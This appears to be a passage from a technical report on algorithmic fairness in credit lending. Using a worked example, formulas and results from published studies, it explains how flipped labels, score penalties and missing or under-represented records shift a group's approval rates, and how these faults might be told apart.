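Suppose the two groups in the running example are the same size and the flip rate is 0.1. In one version, the only proxy is the applicant's district, which is unrelated to repayment. District A is home to 80% of the protected group and 20% of the comparison group, and the rest live in district B.

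| What the model can tell about group | Protected group approved | Comparison group approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group known exactly | 28% | 50% | 22 points |
| District only | 35% | 43% | 8 points |
| Nothing | 39% | 39% | 0 |

When the model has no information about applicants' group, the gap between groups disappears, but biased labels still reduce approvals. The lender approves about 789 of 2,000 applicants, compared with 778 when the model has exact group information and 1,000 when the labels are correct. Good applicants from the comparison group now account for half of the lost approvals.

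The effect also depends on the size of the protected group. If the group made up a tenth of applicants instead of half, and the model could not infer group membership, scores would fall by only 1% and the approval rate would be 48% for everyone. But the comparison group would be nine times as large as the protected group, so it would account for nine tenths of the loans lost.

Training a second model to predict group membership from the other features shows how strong the proxies are. The usual score is the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the features identify the group perfectly. Predicting group from the districts above gives an AUC of 0.80.

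In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested the link between proxies and inherited bias on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct. They then raised men's scores by b points on average, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained a regression model on the altered scores. The model's inputs excluded the applicants' gender but included text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text.

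The researchers proved that the bias such a model inherits is the product of two numbers. The first is the difference the biased labels create between the groups, here 2b. The second is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is male changes when someone rewrites the application to look male instead of female. The proof assumes that the change to the scores depends only on group, so it does not exactly cover random flips, which lower strong applicants' scores by more points than weak applicants' scores.

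In the admissions data, the model inherited about nine tenths of the injected difference (0.91). With b at 2.5, almost no women ranked in the top 20% of applicants. The embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996, and removing names, pronouns and other obvious cues reduced the AUC only to 0.81. Replacing the embeddings with 396 criteria drawn up with admissions staff reduced it to 0.62, and changing an application's apparent gender then had almost no effect on the model's prediction.

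The programme in this simulation admits a fixed share of applicants, so each woman who drops out of the top 20% makes room for a man. The same would happen at a lender with a fixed budget. If the lender in the running example had 1,000 applicants from each group but money for only 1,000 loans, and gave the model each applicant's group, a flip rate of 0.1 would lead it to approve 39% of the protected group and 61% of the comparison group. The gap would be about as large as with a fixed cutoff, but part of it would come from extra loans to the comparison group.

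In one health care study, telling the model patients' race widened a disparity between groups. Mhasawade and colleagues used a synthetic data set of 48,784 patient-years, modelled on the records behind a real programme for patients with high medical needs. They trained a model to predict medical spending, which understates the needs of Black patients because they have had less access to care. Among patients with the same predicted risk, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients. Adding race to the inputs brought the two groups' spending into line at the score used for the programme, so the model looked fairer when judged by spending, but the difference in chronic conditions grew. The conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that chronic conditions are an unbiased measure of need.

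### Flipped labels in real data sets

Ceccon and colleagues left the protected attribute out of the inputs in their bias-injection experiments, so group membership could affect their models' predictions only through proxies. The table shows the equal opportunity gap for logistic regression, which is the comparison group's true positive rate minus the protected group's. The last column gives the largest standard deviation over ten repetitions among the four gaps in each row. A positive label means good credit in German Credit, earnings of more than $50,000 in Adult, having a job in Folktables and not reoffending in Compas.

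| Data set | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, 80% flipped | Gap, all flipped | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, by age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Adult, by gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Folktables, by race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Compas, by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

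The gap grew most in Adult, where the proxies are strongest, and changed little in the two data sets with weak proxies. But a small gap does not mean that the wrong labels did little harm. The true positive rates of the separate groups are more informative:

| Data set | Protected group, no flips | Protected group, all flipped | Comparison group, no flips | Comparison group, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
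| German Credit | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Adult | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Folktables | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Compas | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

In the Adult dataset, almost all of the drop in positive predictions was among women. In the Compas dataset, the model made far fewer positive predictions for both groups, so the gap was slightly smaller than with the original labels. A support vector classifier trained on the same Compas data predicted a negative outcome for everyone, so the gap was zero.

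Ceccon and colleagues attribute the differences between data sets to the strength of the proxies. That fits Adult, but it cannot explain why the comparison group lost 63 percentage points in Compas and only 8 in Folktables, where the proxies are about equally weak. Much of that difference is probably due to the size of the protected group, which makes up 40% of the people in Compas and 11% in Folktables. If the features revealed nothing about group and every positive label in the protected group were flipped, a person's true 0.7 chance of a positive label would appear as 0.42 in Compas and 0.62 in Folktables. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, that person would fail in Compas and pass in Folktables.

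To test the role of proxies more directly, the researchers repeatedly removed the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute and retrained the model, until the remaining features revealed almost nothing about group. In both Adult and Folktables, flipping labels widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker. This decline was larger in Adult, which started with stronger proxies. Removing features gives better evidence than comparing data sets, which differ in many other ways. But each removed feature may also have helped to predict the label, so some of the decline could come from the model having less information about everyone.

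The result for German Credit is the least certain because its test set is small. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap rose by 0.03, far less than the standard deviation of 0.14. For logistic regression, the increase was statistically significant only when every positive label in the younger group was flipped. For the random forest, flipping 20% of labels produced a statistically significant drop in the true positive rate for younger applicants, from 0.90 to 0.80.

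The effect could be larger at a real lender than in these figures. If the models used a cutoff of 0.5, a flip rate of 0.2 would raise the effective cutoff to at most 0.625, the value for applicants whose age can be inferred exactly from their features. If a lender used a cutoff of 0.8, the same flip rate would raise the effective cutoff for those applicants to 1.

Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem in German Credit either. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good borrowers and the share of bad borrowers that the model classifies correctly, was 0.66 with no flips and 0.70 with all of them. The difference is within the noise, but a stricter model can score higher on this measure by rejecting more bad borrowers, even if it also rejects more good ones.

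### Errors that fall on borderline applicants

A score penalty mislabels only borderline good borrowers, while random label flips also mislabel outstanding ones, so what a model learns about the strongest applicants depends on the type of label bias.

To compare lowering scores with flipping labels in the running example, suppose that each applicant has a hidden score and is a good borrower if that score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the hidden scores of applicants with the same features follow a normal distribution. Lowering the protected group's scores by about 0.29 standard deviations gives 80 of its 800 good borrowers a bad label, the same number that a flip rate of 0.1 would.

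| True chance of repaying | Score learned from random flips | Score learned from a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

With a cutoff of 0.8, the lender approves 32% of the group under the penalty and 28% under random flips. The difference grows with the number of errors. If 160 good borrowers have the wrong label, the lender approves nobody under random flips but still approves 21% under the penalty, because applicants who are nearly certain to repay rarely fall below the threshold. With a cutoff of 0.5, the penalty is more harmful because it pushes some applicants with about a 0.6 chance of repaying below the cutoff, while random flips leave the whole group above it.

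A lender needs to know which good borrowers are mislabeled, as well as how many. If loan officers refused some young applicants regardless of merit, a cautious lender's model could reject nearly all young people. If the officers only held every young applicant to a slightly higher standard, the strongest would still get loans.

Simulated penalties also caused substantial harm. In the loan simulation that Baumann describes, the model's accuracy on the true labels falls steadily as the penalty on women's recorded repayment grows. The scores also come to understate how often people with a given score are truly creditworthy.

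Legast and colleagues trained random forests on student records without any fairness repair and found an effect in the same direction. Unlike Ceccon and colleagues, they gave their models the protected attribute, so the models could penalise the group directly. As the penalty grew, accuracy on the original labels fell and the gaps between the groups' error rates widened. The models also became less consistent, more often giving different predictions to students with similar features.

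The overall figures did not always show this harm. In the social science course, where men made up less than 12% of the class, the penalty had very little effect on measures for the whole class. The harm to the men showed up only when the researchers measured the two groups separately.

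## How under-representation changes a group's approvals

Missing records can lower a group's approvals even when every label is correct, and how much depends mainly on why the records are missing. If a lender lost a random half of the protected group's files, the remaining members would still repay as often as the whole group does at each level of income and debt, so a model could learn the right pattern from them. If the lender lost mostly the files of borrowers who repaid, the group would look riskier than it is, and collecting more files in the same way would not help.

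### Random removal and small samples

Suppose a program randomly deletes half of the protected group's rows in the running example. If the model takes group membership as an input, the effective cutoff stays at 0.8 and the lender still approves about half of the group.

Randomly removing a group's records makes lending decisions about the group more erratic, because smaller samples give less precise estimates, but it doesn't by itself push approvals steadily down. Consider a lender that estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from the share of similar past applicants who repaid, and approves the loan if that share is above 0.8. Applicants with a true chance of 0.85 should be approved. With 400 records of such people, the lender would wrongly reject them less than 1% of the time, but with only 25 records it would do so 32% of the time. Errors can also favour the group. With 25 records,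 the lender would wrongly approve applicants with a true chance of 0.75 in 21% of cases.

Many learning algorithms have safeguards against drawing conclusions from too few records, and these can work against a small group. The random forests that Legast and colleagues trained need at least 10 records in every leaf, the end of a branch, where a tree makes its estimate. If only eight members of the protected group share some combination of features, a tree has to pool them with other people to make an estimate. The forests did rely less on group membership as the groups became more unequal in size. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, also warns that larger groups dominate the learning, especially when the outcome is rare, as default often is. The model may then never learn what distinguishes the good borrowers in the smaller group.

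A model that ignores group membership judges the small group by everyone else's pattern. This does no harm if the pattern fits.

### When the same credit score means different things

The pattern does not hold if people with the same features repay at different rates in the two groups. Suppose a credit score is the only feature, scores have the same distribution in both groups, and members of the protected group are 8 percentage points more likely to repay at any given score. This could happen, for instance, if the score ignored rent payments and the protected group contained many reliable tenants.

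The protected group's chances still run evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, so the comparison group's run from 0.52 to 0.92. With a cutoff of 0.8, the lender should approve 50% of the protected group and 30% of the comparison group. But a model that cannot see group learns the average chance at each score. If the protected group supplies a share w of the records, this average is 0.08 × (1 − w) below the group's true chance. The group's effective cutoff is therefore:

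0.8 + 0.08 × (1 − w)

| Protected group's share of the records | Effective cutoff for the protected group | Approval rate, both groups | True positive rate, protected group | True positive rate, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.840 | 40% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.856 | 36% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.876 | 31% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| None | 0.880 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Leaving the group out completely lowers its approval rate by 20 percentage points, and raising its share of the records to half restores only 10 of those points. At that share, the added records also lead the lender to approve 40% of the comparison group when only 30% deserve it, and the lender loses money on average on the extra loans. A model given group membership or the rent payments as an input would approve 50% of the protected group even if the group supplied a small share of the records, provided there were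 enough of them for a reliable estimate.

The harm appears only when the decisions are compared with the correct ones, or when the protected group's true positive rate is tracked as the group's share of the records changes. It does not appear in the two usual fairness measures, because the approval gap is zero in every row and the groups' true positive rates never differ by more than 0.01.

If the protected group were 0.08 *less* likely to repay at the same score, a lender with few records of the group would instead approve too many of its members. Both cases seem to exist at one real lender. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The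 platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same risk variables, without race or gender. This model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors, though the researchers say this would break fair lending law for a US lender. Their evidence concerns interest rates on approved loans rather than approvals, and the platform had to guess borrowers' gender from their first names. The evidence still supports the worked example's main assumption that the same file can mean different things in different groups.

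The interviews in *Mindsets and Management* (2025) also support this, but more weakly. Staff at financial technology companies agreed that women repay better than men. One of them also said that women get smaller loans on average, which may partly explain the difference. Better repayment overall also does not prove that women repay better than men with the same score.

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and their colleagues used a large data set from a global online lender to simulate the uses of gender data that different laws allow. According to a summary in *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), removing records to balance the numbers of men and women reduced discrimination by only 9.43%, and leaving gender out of the model made discrimination worse. Balancing would be expected to help only modestly if the model's main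 problem is that it cannot distinguish men's records from women's.

### When good borrowers are more likely to be missing

Outcome-dependent omission misleads even a model that knows everyone's group. Suppose that the records keep only a share b of the protected group's good borrowers but all of its bad ones. This multiplies the odds of repaying by b, so the lender approves an applicant with a true chance p if:

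b × p / (1 − p) > t / (1 − t)

Solving for p gives the effective cutoff:

p > t / (t + b × (1 − t))

If half of a group's good borrowers are missing from the training data, the effective cutoff rises from 0.8 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.889. A flip rate of 0.1 produces the same effective cutoff. In general, omission and random flips have the same effect on approvals when f = (1 − t) × (1 − b), where f is the flip rate, t is the original cutoff, and b is the share of good borrowers who remain in the data.

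| Share of good borrowers kept | Effective cutoff | Approval rate | Flip rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.800 | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.842 | 39% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 28% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.941 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.976 | 6% | 0.18 |

At a cutoff of 0.8, omitting the records of 400 good borrowers does as much damage as mislabelling 80 as defaulters. Omitting a good borrower removes one repayment from the records. Mislabelling one also adds a default, which counts as much as four repayments at this cutoff, so each wrong label does five times as much harm as each omission. The ratio would be two at a cutoff of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. Omission also never raises the effective cutoff to 1 while some good borrowers remain, whereas at a flip rate of 0.2 the lender rejects the whole group.

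If group membership is not an input, the model spreads the effect of under-representation over everyone with similar features, as it does with wrong labels. With two groups of equal size and no proxies for group membership, removing half of the protected group's good borrowers from the training data has the same effect as removing a quarter of all good borrowers, and the lender approves 39% of each group.

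When a group's bad borrowers are missing from the training data, the group looks safer than it is. Removing half of them doubles the apparent odds of repayment, which lowers the effective cutoff to 0.667 and raises the group's approval rate to 83%. Some of the extra loans go to people with only a two-in-three chance of repaying. Repayment data can have this fault because they leave out applicants the lender rejected.

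The effect of omitting positives also depends on how well the features predict repayment. Omission can cause the same sudden collapse in approvals that Blum and Stangl describe for wrong labels. In their illustration, a third of the people whom the best possible rule accepts are true negatives, and only a third of the group's positives stay in the records. Negatives then outnumber positives in the records even among the people this rule accepts, so the model that makes the fewest errors on these records rejects the entire group. If the best rule never made a mistake, it would accept no negatives, and a model with enough data would still find it however many positives were missing.

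### What happened when researchers removed a group

Ceccon and colleagues tested random removal on seven real data sets, using Adult twice, once with women and once with unmarried people as the protected group. The table shows the equal opportunity gap and the protected group's true positive rate. All results are from logistic regression except those for the two sets of medical images. The Crime data set describes communities rather than people, and its positive label means a low rate of violent crime.

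| Data set | Protected group's share | Gap, none removed | Gap, 80% removed | Gap, all removed | Protected group's rate, none removed | Protected group's rate, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, by age | 19% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Adult, by gender | 32% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Adult, by marital status | 52% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
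| Compas, by race | 40% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Crime, by race | 42% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Folktables, by race | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 46% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 14% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Most of the gaps hardly changed. Even with 80% of the protected group removed from the training data, no gap grew by more than 0.02. The researchers conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises under-representation.

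Women in Adult are the main exception. Removing 80% of them made almost no difference, but removing them all raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. The random forest's gap rose from 0.10 to 0.30. One likely reason is that Adult records a person's role in the household, with separate categories for husbands and wives, and married people in the data are far more likely to have high incomes. A model trained only on men can learn this about husbands but not about wives. A fifth of the women would include enough wives for the model to learn it, which would explain why the gap grew sharply only when all of them were removed. A lender could face the same problem if a kind of income or employment occurred almost entirely in one group.

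The approval gap barely reflects the model's additional errors on high-income women. It rose only from 0.18 to 0.20, because just 11% of the women in Adult have high incomes. If the model misses another 12% of this group, the positive rate for all women falls by little more than one percentage point.

The networks also performed worse on women's chest X-rays when they were trained only on men's. The true positive rate for women fell from 0.44 to 0.39, while the rate for men went from 0.46 to 0.45. Removing the women's X-rays also cut the training data almost in half, but the men's rate barely changed, which suggests that the smaller amount of data was not the main cause of the women's drop.

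Training only on married people raised the true positive rate for unmarried people in the Adult dataset, from 0.35 to 0.51 with the random forest. About 45% of the married people have high incomes, compared with 7% of the unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people probably overestimates unmarried people's chances of a high income. It correctly identifies more of the high earners partly because it predicts high income more often. In lending, the same overestimation would lead to more defaults, so the higher rate is not clearly an improvement for the group.

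### Weak features and small data sets

The student records that Legast and colleagues used suit this question because the groups start out with nearly equal pass rates and the researchers could weaken the features on purpose. They made a harder version of each of the two large Open University data sets by keeping only 9 of the 17 features. The features kept describe the students and their course registration, such as region and earlier education, but not how the students used the course website.

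Random removal had a negligible effect on the random forests in both data sets, with strong or weak features. It reduced accuracy more in the Portuguese course, which has far fewer students and a larger difference in pass rates. The effect was smaller in the version where boys and girls pass equally often. Removing students at random from the whole class, instead of from one group, showed that the smaller training set alone accounted for the remaining loss of fairness, because forests with little data more often predict the most common label.

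Self-selection, which makes the protected group look better than it is, had a negligible effect in the large data sets with all 17 features. With 9 features, the forests used group membership to make up for the lost information, and the distorted group pattern affected their predictions. Fairness between groups fell most in the social science course, where men are 12% of the students, while overall accuracy fell more in the science course, where men are 82%. Self-selection also reduced fairness in both versions of the small Portuguese data set.

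With the weaker features, dropping the protected group worked better than training on a distorted sample of it. The forests trained without any men were overall at least as good as those trained on the full, undistorted data. This makes sense if the same rule fits both groups, because a model can then learn it from the comparison group alone. Blum and Stangl exclude this case at the start of their analysis because biased data about the protected group would hardly matter in it. In the credit score example above, by contrast, no single rule fits both groups. The Portuguese data sets were too small for the remedy to work.

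"Malicious" selection, which distorts both groups at once, did little damage in the large data sets with all the features until the rate of removal was extreme. The cutoff formula helps to explain why. Removing half of the protected group's positives and half of the comparison group's negatives raises the effective cutoff from the usual 0.5 to 0.67 for the protected group and lowers it to 0.33 for the comparison group. Only students with a true chance between 0.33 and 0.67 get a prediction that depends on their group. If the features predict well, few students are in that range. With the 9 weaker features, many more students are in it, and the forests became clearly unfair.

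Lenders are probably closer to the weak-feature case. In the running example, no feature separates applicants who will repay from those who won't, and the cutoff is in the middle of their range. Under malicious selection of the same strength, the lender would approve 28% of the protected group and 83% of an equally creditworthy comparison group. Real credit data can also be hard to predict from. Ceccon and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on the unaltered German Credit data, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

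### Could these experiments have missed the harm?

The common view that representation is central to fairness rests largely on kinds of data other than credit data. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) cites a standard example, two face data sets in which 86.2% and 79.6% of the subjects have light skin. A network that works from pixels has to learn how a facial feature looks on different skin, so the same rule may well not fit everyone. The argument also applies to lending wherever a feature means different things in different groups, and the audit by Coots and colleagues suggests that some features do.

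Harm of this kind would have been hard to detect in several of the data sets. If the groups in Folktables differed in the same way as those in the credit score example, removing the protected group completely from the training data would lower its true positive rate only from 0.38 to 0.35, because it supplies just 11% of the records. The rate that Ceccon and colleagues measured varied by about 0.04 between repetitions, enough to hide such a loss. In German Credit, on the same assumption, the rate would fall from 0.39 to 0.35, but the measured rate had a standard deviation of 0.13.

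Compas is a fairer test because its protected group makes up 40% of the data and the measurements are more precise. A comparable loss in the group's true positive rate would be about 9 percentage points, but the rate rose by 4 points. So weak tests don't explain all the null results, though the test on the only loan data set is among the weakest.

The skin images have limitations as a test for the harm that the face data sets suggest, although they look like the best place to find it. The researchers counted the four lighter skin types on a six-point scale as "light", so the training data still included medium skin tones when the "dark" group was removed. The test set contains only about 65 dark-skinned patients with a positive label, too few to detect a small change in the true positive rate. The gap in balanced accuracy, which also counts errors on negative cases, did show a statistically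 significant change, from −0.01 with nobody removed to 0.04 with 80% removed.

All of these experiments also start from the protected group's existing share of the records and reduce it, whereas people who call for better representation usually want to increase it. In the credit score example, a group that supplies 11% of the records has a 32% approval rate. Removing the group from the data lowers that rate by 2 percentage points, while raising its share to half increases the rate by 8. An experiment that only removes records would therefore miss most of what better representation could achieve.

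Ceccon and colleagues urge readers not to use their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, high-quality records of a disadvantaged group for testing a model before using them for training. Legast and colleagues agree, provided the comparison group's data are good enough to train on. Though neither team mentions it, testing on these records would also show a lender whether a model trained mostly on other people underestimates the group, and therefore whether adding the group's records to the training data would help.

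### Small groups are also harder to measure

A small group makes a fairness test less precise, and only a larger sample can reduce this random error. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) separates random error from systematic error in a simulated population of 50,000, where the analyst has only a noisy measure of group membership. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people steadily reduced the random error in one group's false negative rate but did not reduce the systematic error. Random error was larger than systematic error in most scenarios, and it is likely to be worse for very small groups, which often make up less than 1% of a real sample.

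Imbalance can also make a fairness score misleading. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, simulated 5,000 loan applicants, about 10% of whom belonged to a minority. All features, including income, debt and credit score, had the same distribution in both groups, and group membership had no effect on who got a loan. The researchers trained four kinds of model on 70% of the applicants, without using group membership as an input.

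The models predicted outcomes about as accurately for the minority as for the majority, even though they were trained on only about 350 minority records. Logistic regression's average error, the distance between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, was 0.052 for the minority and 0.057 for the majority. This would be expected when under-representation is random and the same rule fits both groups.

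The researchers then made the minority's predictions less accurate by adding random noise, which could turn a predicted chance of 0.8 into 0.31 or 0.97. The minority's average error roughly doubled for three of the models and rose by 30% for the fourth, a neural network. Yet the fairness score, on which 1 is best, rose for all four models, including from 0.59 to 0.72 for logistic regression.

The score compares how the two groups' errors accumulate as shares of the total error. A group with 10% of the applicants normally accounts for about 10% of the error, so its curve differs from the majority's even if the model treats both groups alike. Doubling the minority's errors raised its share from about 9% to 18%, which made the two curves more similar. The researchers also used a statistical test that subtracts the difference expected from group size alone. The test found no significant disparity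 for any model before the damage and a significant one for every model afterwards.

The researchers added the noise after training, so the simulation shows how imbalance affects measurement but cannot show that imbalance makes a model worse. Even the corrected test does not identify the cause of a disparity. The researchers applied it to 446,902 mortgage applications from New York in 2017, where the minority group made up 9.4% of applicants, and found a significant difference for all four models. The reported shares imply that lenders turned down about 31% of the minority's applications and 17% of the majority's. When the predicted chances of refusal are mostly well below one half, outcomes are harder to predict in the group with more refusals, so even an accurate model could make larger errors for the minority, however many minority records the training data contained.

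## What happens when both biases are present, and whether the data can tell them apart

In the running example, marking a tenth of the protected group's good borrowers as bad raises the group's effective cutoff from 0.8 to 0.889. Leaving half of its good borrowers out of the records raises it by the same amount. The lender approves the same 28% of the group in both cases, so no one can tell from its decisions which fault is responsible. To fix the problem, the lender would have to correct the labels in the first case and find the missing borrowers in the second.

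### When flipping and omission give the same approvals

The previous section gave the general condition for a match, f = (1 − t) × (1 − b), where f is the flip rate, t is the lender's cutoff and b is the share of good borrowers who remain in the records. It comes from setting the two effective cutoffs, t / (1 − f) and t / (t + b × (1 − t)), equal to each other. Because t is part of the formula, the match holds at one cutoff only. If the lender changed its cutoff, the two sets of records would lead to different approval rates:

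| Lender's cutoff | Correct records | A tenth of good borrowers marked bad | Half of good borrowers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75% | 56% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 0% | 13% |

Flipping and omission also leave different records. Flipping leaves 1,000 records, of which 720 have a good label, a base rate of 72%. Omission leaves 600 records, of which 400 have a good label, a base rate of 66.7%. But a lender that finds 600 records and a base rate of 66.7% does not know what the figures should have been, because only 600 people may have applied and a third of them may really have defaulted.

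Comparing the groups helps only with further assumptions. Blum and Stangl show that if both groups truly have the same base rate and the lender knows which of the two biases is present, it can work out the flip rate or the share of missing people. Suppose the base rate in the data is 80% for the comparison group and 66.7% for the protected group. The lender could conclude that a sixth of the protected group's good borrowers are mislabeled, or that half of its good borrowers are missing.

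At a cutoff of 0.8, guessing the wrong bias happens to do no harm. Both explanations imply that the lender should lower the group's cutoff to 0.667, because 0.8 is also the true base rate. At a cutoff of 0.9, the lender should approve 25% of the group. It approves 36% if it corrects for flipped labels when the problem is missing people, and about 5% if it corrects for missing people when the problem is flipped labels.

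More detailed records can help distinguish the two biases. The two theorems of Favier and colleagues imply that random flips multiply everyone's recorded chance of repaying by the same number, while omission multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Suppose that people with the same features repay equally often in both groups, and that the comparison group's records are correct. The lender can then compare the groups at each level of income and debt. Where the comparison group repays 60% of the time, the protected group's recorded rate would be 54% after flipping and 43% after omission. Where the comparison group repays 95% of the time, it would be 86% after flipping and 90% after omission.

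This test fails if the wrong labels fall on borderline applicants. A penalty on a hidden credit score changes recorded chances in almost the same way as omitting borrowers does. The match is exact if the hidden scores of people with the same features follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal one, because the penalty then multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. A lender could therefore see the pattern that missing borrowers produce even if the data omit no one.

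### Outside facts that would separate them

A lender could count everyone who applied to find out whether records are missing, and compare the applicants' features with those in the data to find out whether the records are missing at random. Favier and colleagues proved that label bias leaves the mix of features unchanged. In the running example, half of the group's records belong to people with a true chance of repaying above 0.8, and flipping labels does not change that share. If half of the good borrowers are missing, the share falls to 46%, because the people most likely to repay are also the most likely to be missing. The lender can make this comparison without knowing who repaid, as long as it has the applications.

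Re-checking labels distinguishes the two biases more clearly. After flipping, 80 of the group's 280 recorded defaulters are good borrowers with the wrong label, so an auditor who checked 100 of the 280 at random would find about 29 mistakes. After omission, the auditor would find none. The mistakes from flipping are most common among people who looked like safe borrowers. Of the recorded defaulters with a true 0.9 chance of repaying, 47% have the wrong label, compared with 13% of those with a 0.6 chance.

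Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested influence functions as a way to choose which records to re-check. An influence function estimates how much a model's error on a test case would change if one training record counted for slightly more. Records that make the model worse on the cases it gets wrong are suspected of being mislabelled. In a set of handwritten fours and nines, they relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. One threshold on the influence score caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones.

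Credit records would be a much harder test for the method. A nine labelled as a four usually looks wrong, but if a good borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying is marked as bad, their record looks just like those of the many similar people who really defaulted. The method also needs test cases with correct labels, or it will count the model's correct predictions as mistakes.

Later repayment can separate the faults as well, if the lender records the new outcomes correctly. The table shows how often members of the protected group would go on to repay at each score, when the model knows their group:

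| Model's score | Repay later if a tenth of good borrowers were marked bad | Repay later if half of good borrowers were missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.70 | 78% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.89 | 99% | 94% |

The two biases differ most clearly at low scores, where the lender normally makes no loans. The lender would have to approve some applicants below the cutoff to see the difference.

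### Both faults in the same records

The two faults can also occur together. Suppose half of the protected group's good borrowers never reach the lender, and its staff then mark a tenth of the remaining ones as bad. Blum and Stangl model the faults in this order. The effective cutoff becomes:

t / (t + b × (1 − f − t))

With the usual numbers this is 0.8 / 0.85, or 0.941, and the lender approves 15% of the group. Each bias alone lowers the group's approval rate by 22 percentage points. Together they lower it by 35 points, less than the 44 points their separate effects add up to.

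The combined effect depends on which fault comes first. Suppose instead that all the good borrowers apply, the staff mislabel a tenth of them, and the lender then loses half of the files with a good label. The records again contain 360 good labels, but 80 good borrowers now have a bad label instead of 40, because the lender lost none of the mislabelled files. The effective cutoff rises to 0.988, and the lender approves 3% of the group. Together the faults now lower the approval rate by 47 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. A simulation that injects both faults therefore has to specify their order.

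The two biases can also cancel out in a group's base rate. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of a group is truly positive and the features predict the true label perfectly. Two thirds of the negatives are missing from the data, and half of the positives are wrongly labelled negative. Out of 1,000 people, 500 remain and 125 of them are labelled positive, so the base rate is still a quarter. But half of the people the best rule would accept are now labelled negative, so a model that minimises errors on these records does equally well by following that rule or by rejecting the whole group.

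The same thing can happen in the running example. If a tenth of the good borrowers are labeled bad and half of the bad borrowers are missing, 900 records remain and the base rate is still 80%. At a cutoff of 0.8, the lender approves the right people, but at 0.9 it would approve nobody in the group instead of 25%, and at 0.7 it would approve 91% instead of 75%. A normal base rate is therefore weak evidence that the records are sound.

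### Is it better to leave out a badly labelled group?

Ceccon and colleagues tested whether a group's records still help a model when some labels are wrong. They trained models with the whole protected group and with none of it, first with the original labels and then with 20% of the group's positive labels flipped. The table shows how much the gap in true positive rates changed when they left the group out. A negative number means the gap was smaller without the group. The last column is calculated from the gaps they measured when they injected each fault separately.

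| Data set | Original labels | 20% flipped | 20% flipped, from the separate experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, by age | −0.01 ± 0.15 | −0.09 ± 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Adult, by gender | 0.13 ± 0.07 | −0.01 ± 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Adult, by marital status | −0.07 ± 0.05 | −0.13 ± 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Compas, by race | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Crime, by race | −0.05 ± 0.17 | −0.11 ± 0.17 | −0.11 |
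| Folktables, by race | 0.00 ± 0.06 | −0.01 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.02 ± 0.07 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | −0.05 |

With flipped labels, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases. The researchers conclude that omitting a group completely can be better than training on even mildly biased labels for it.

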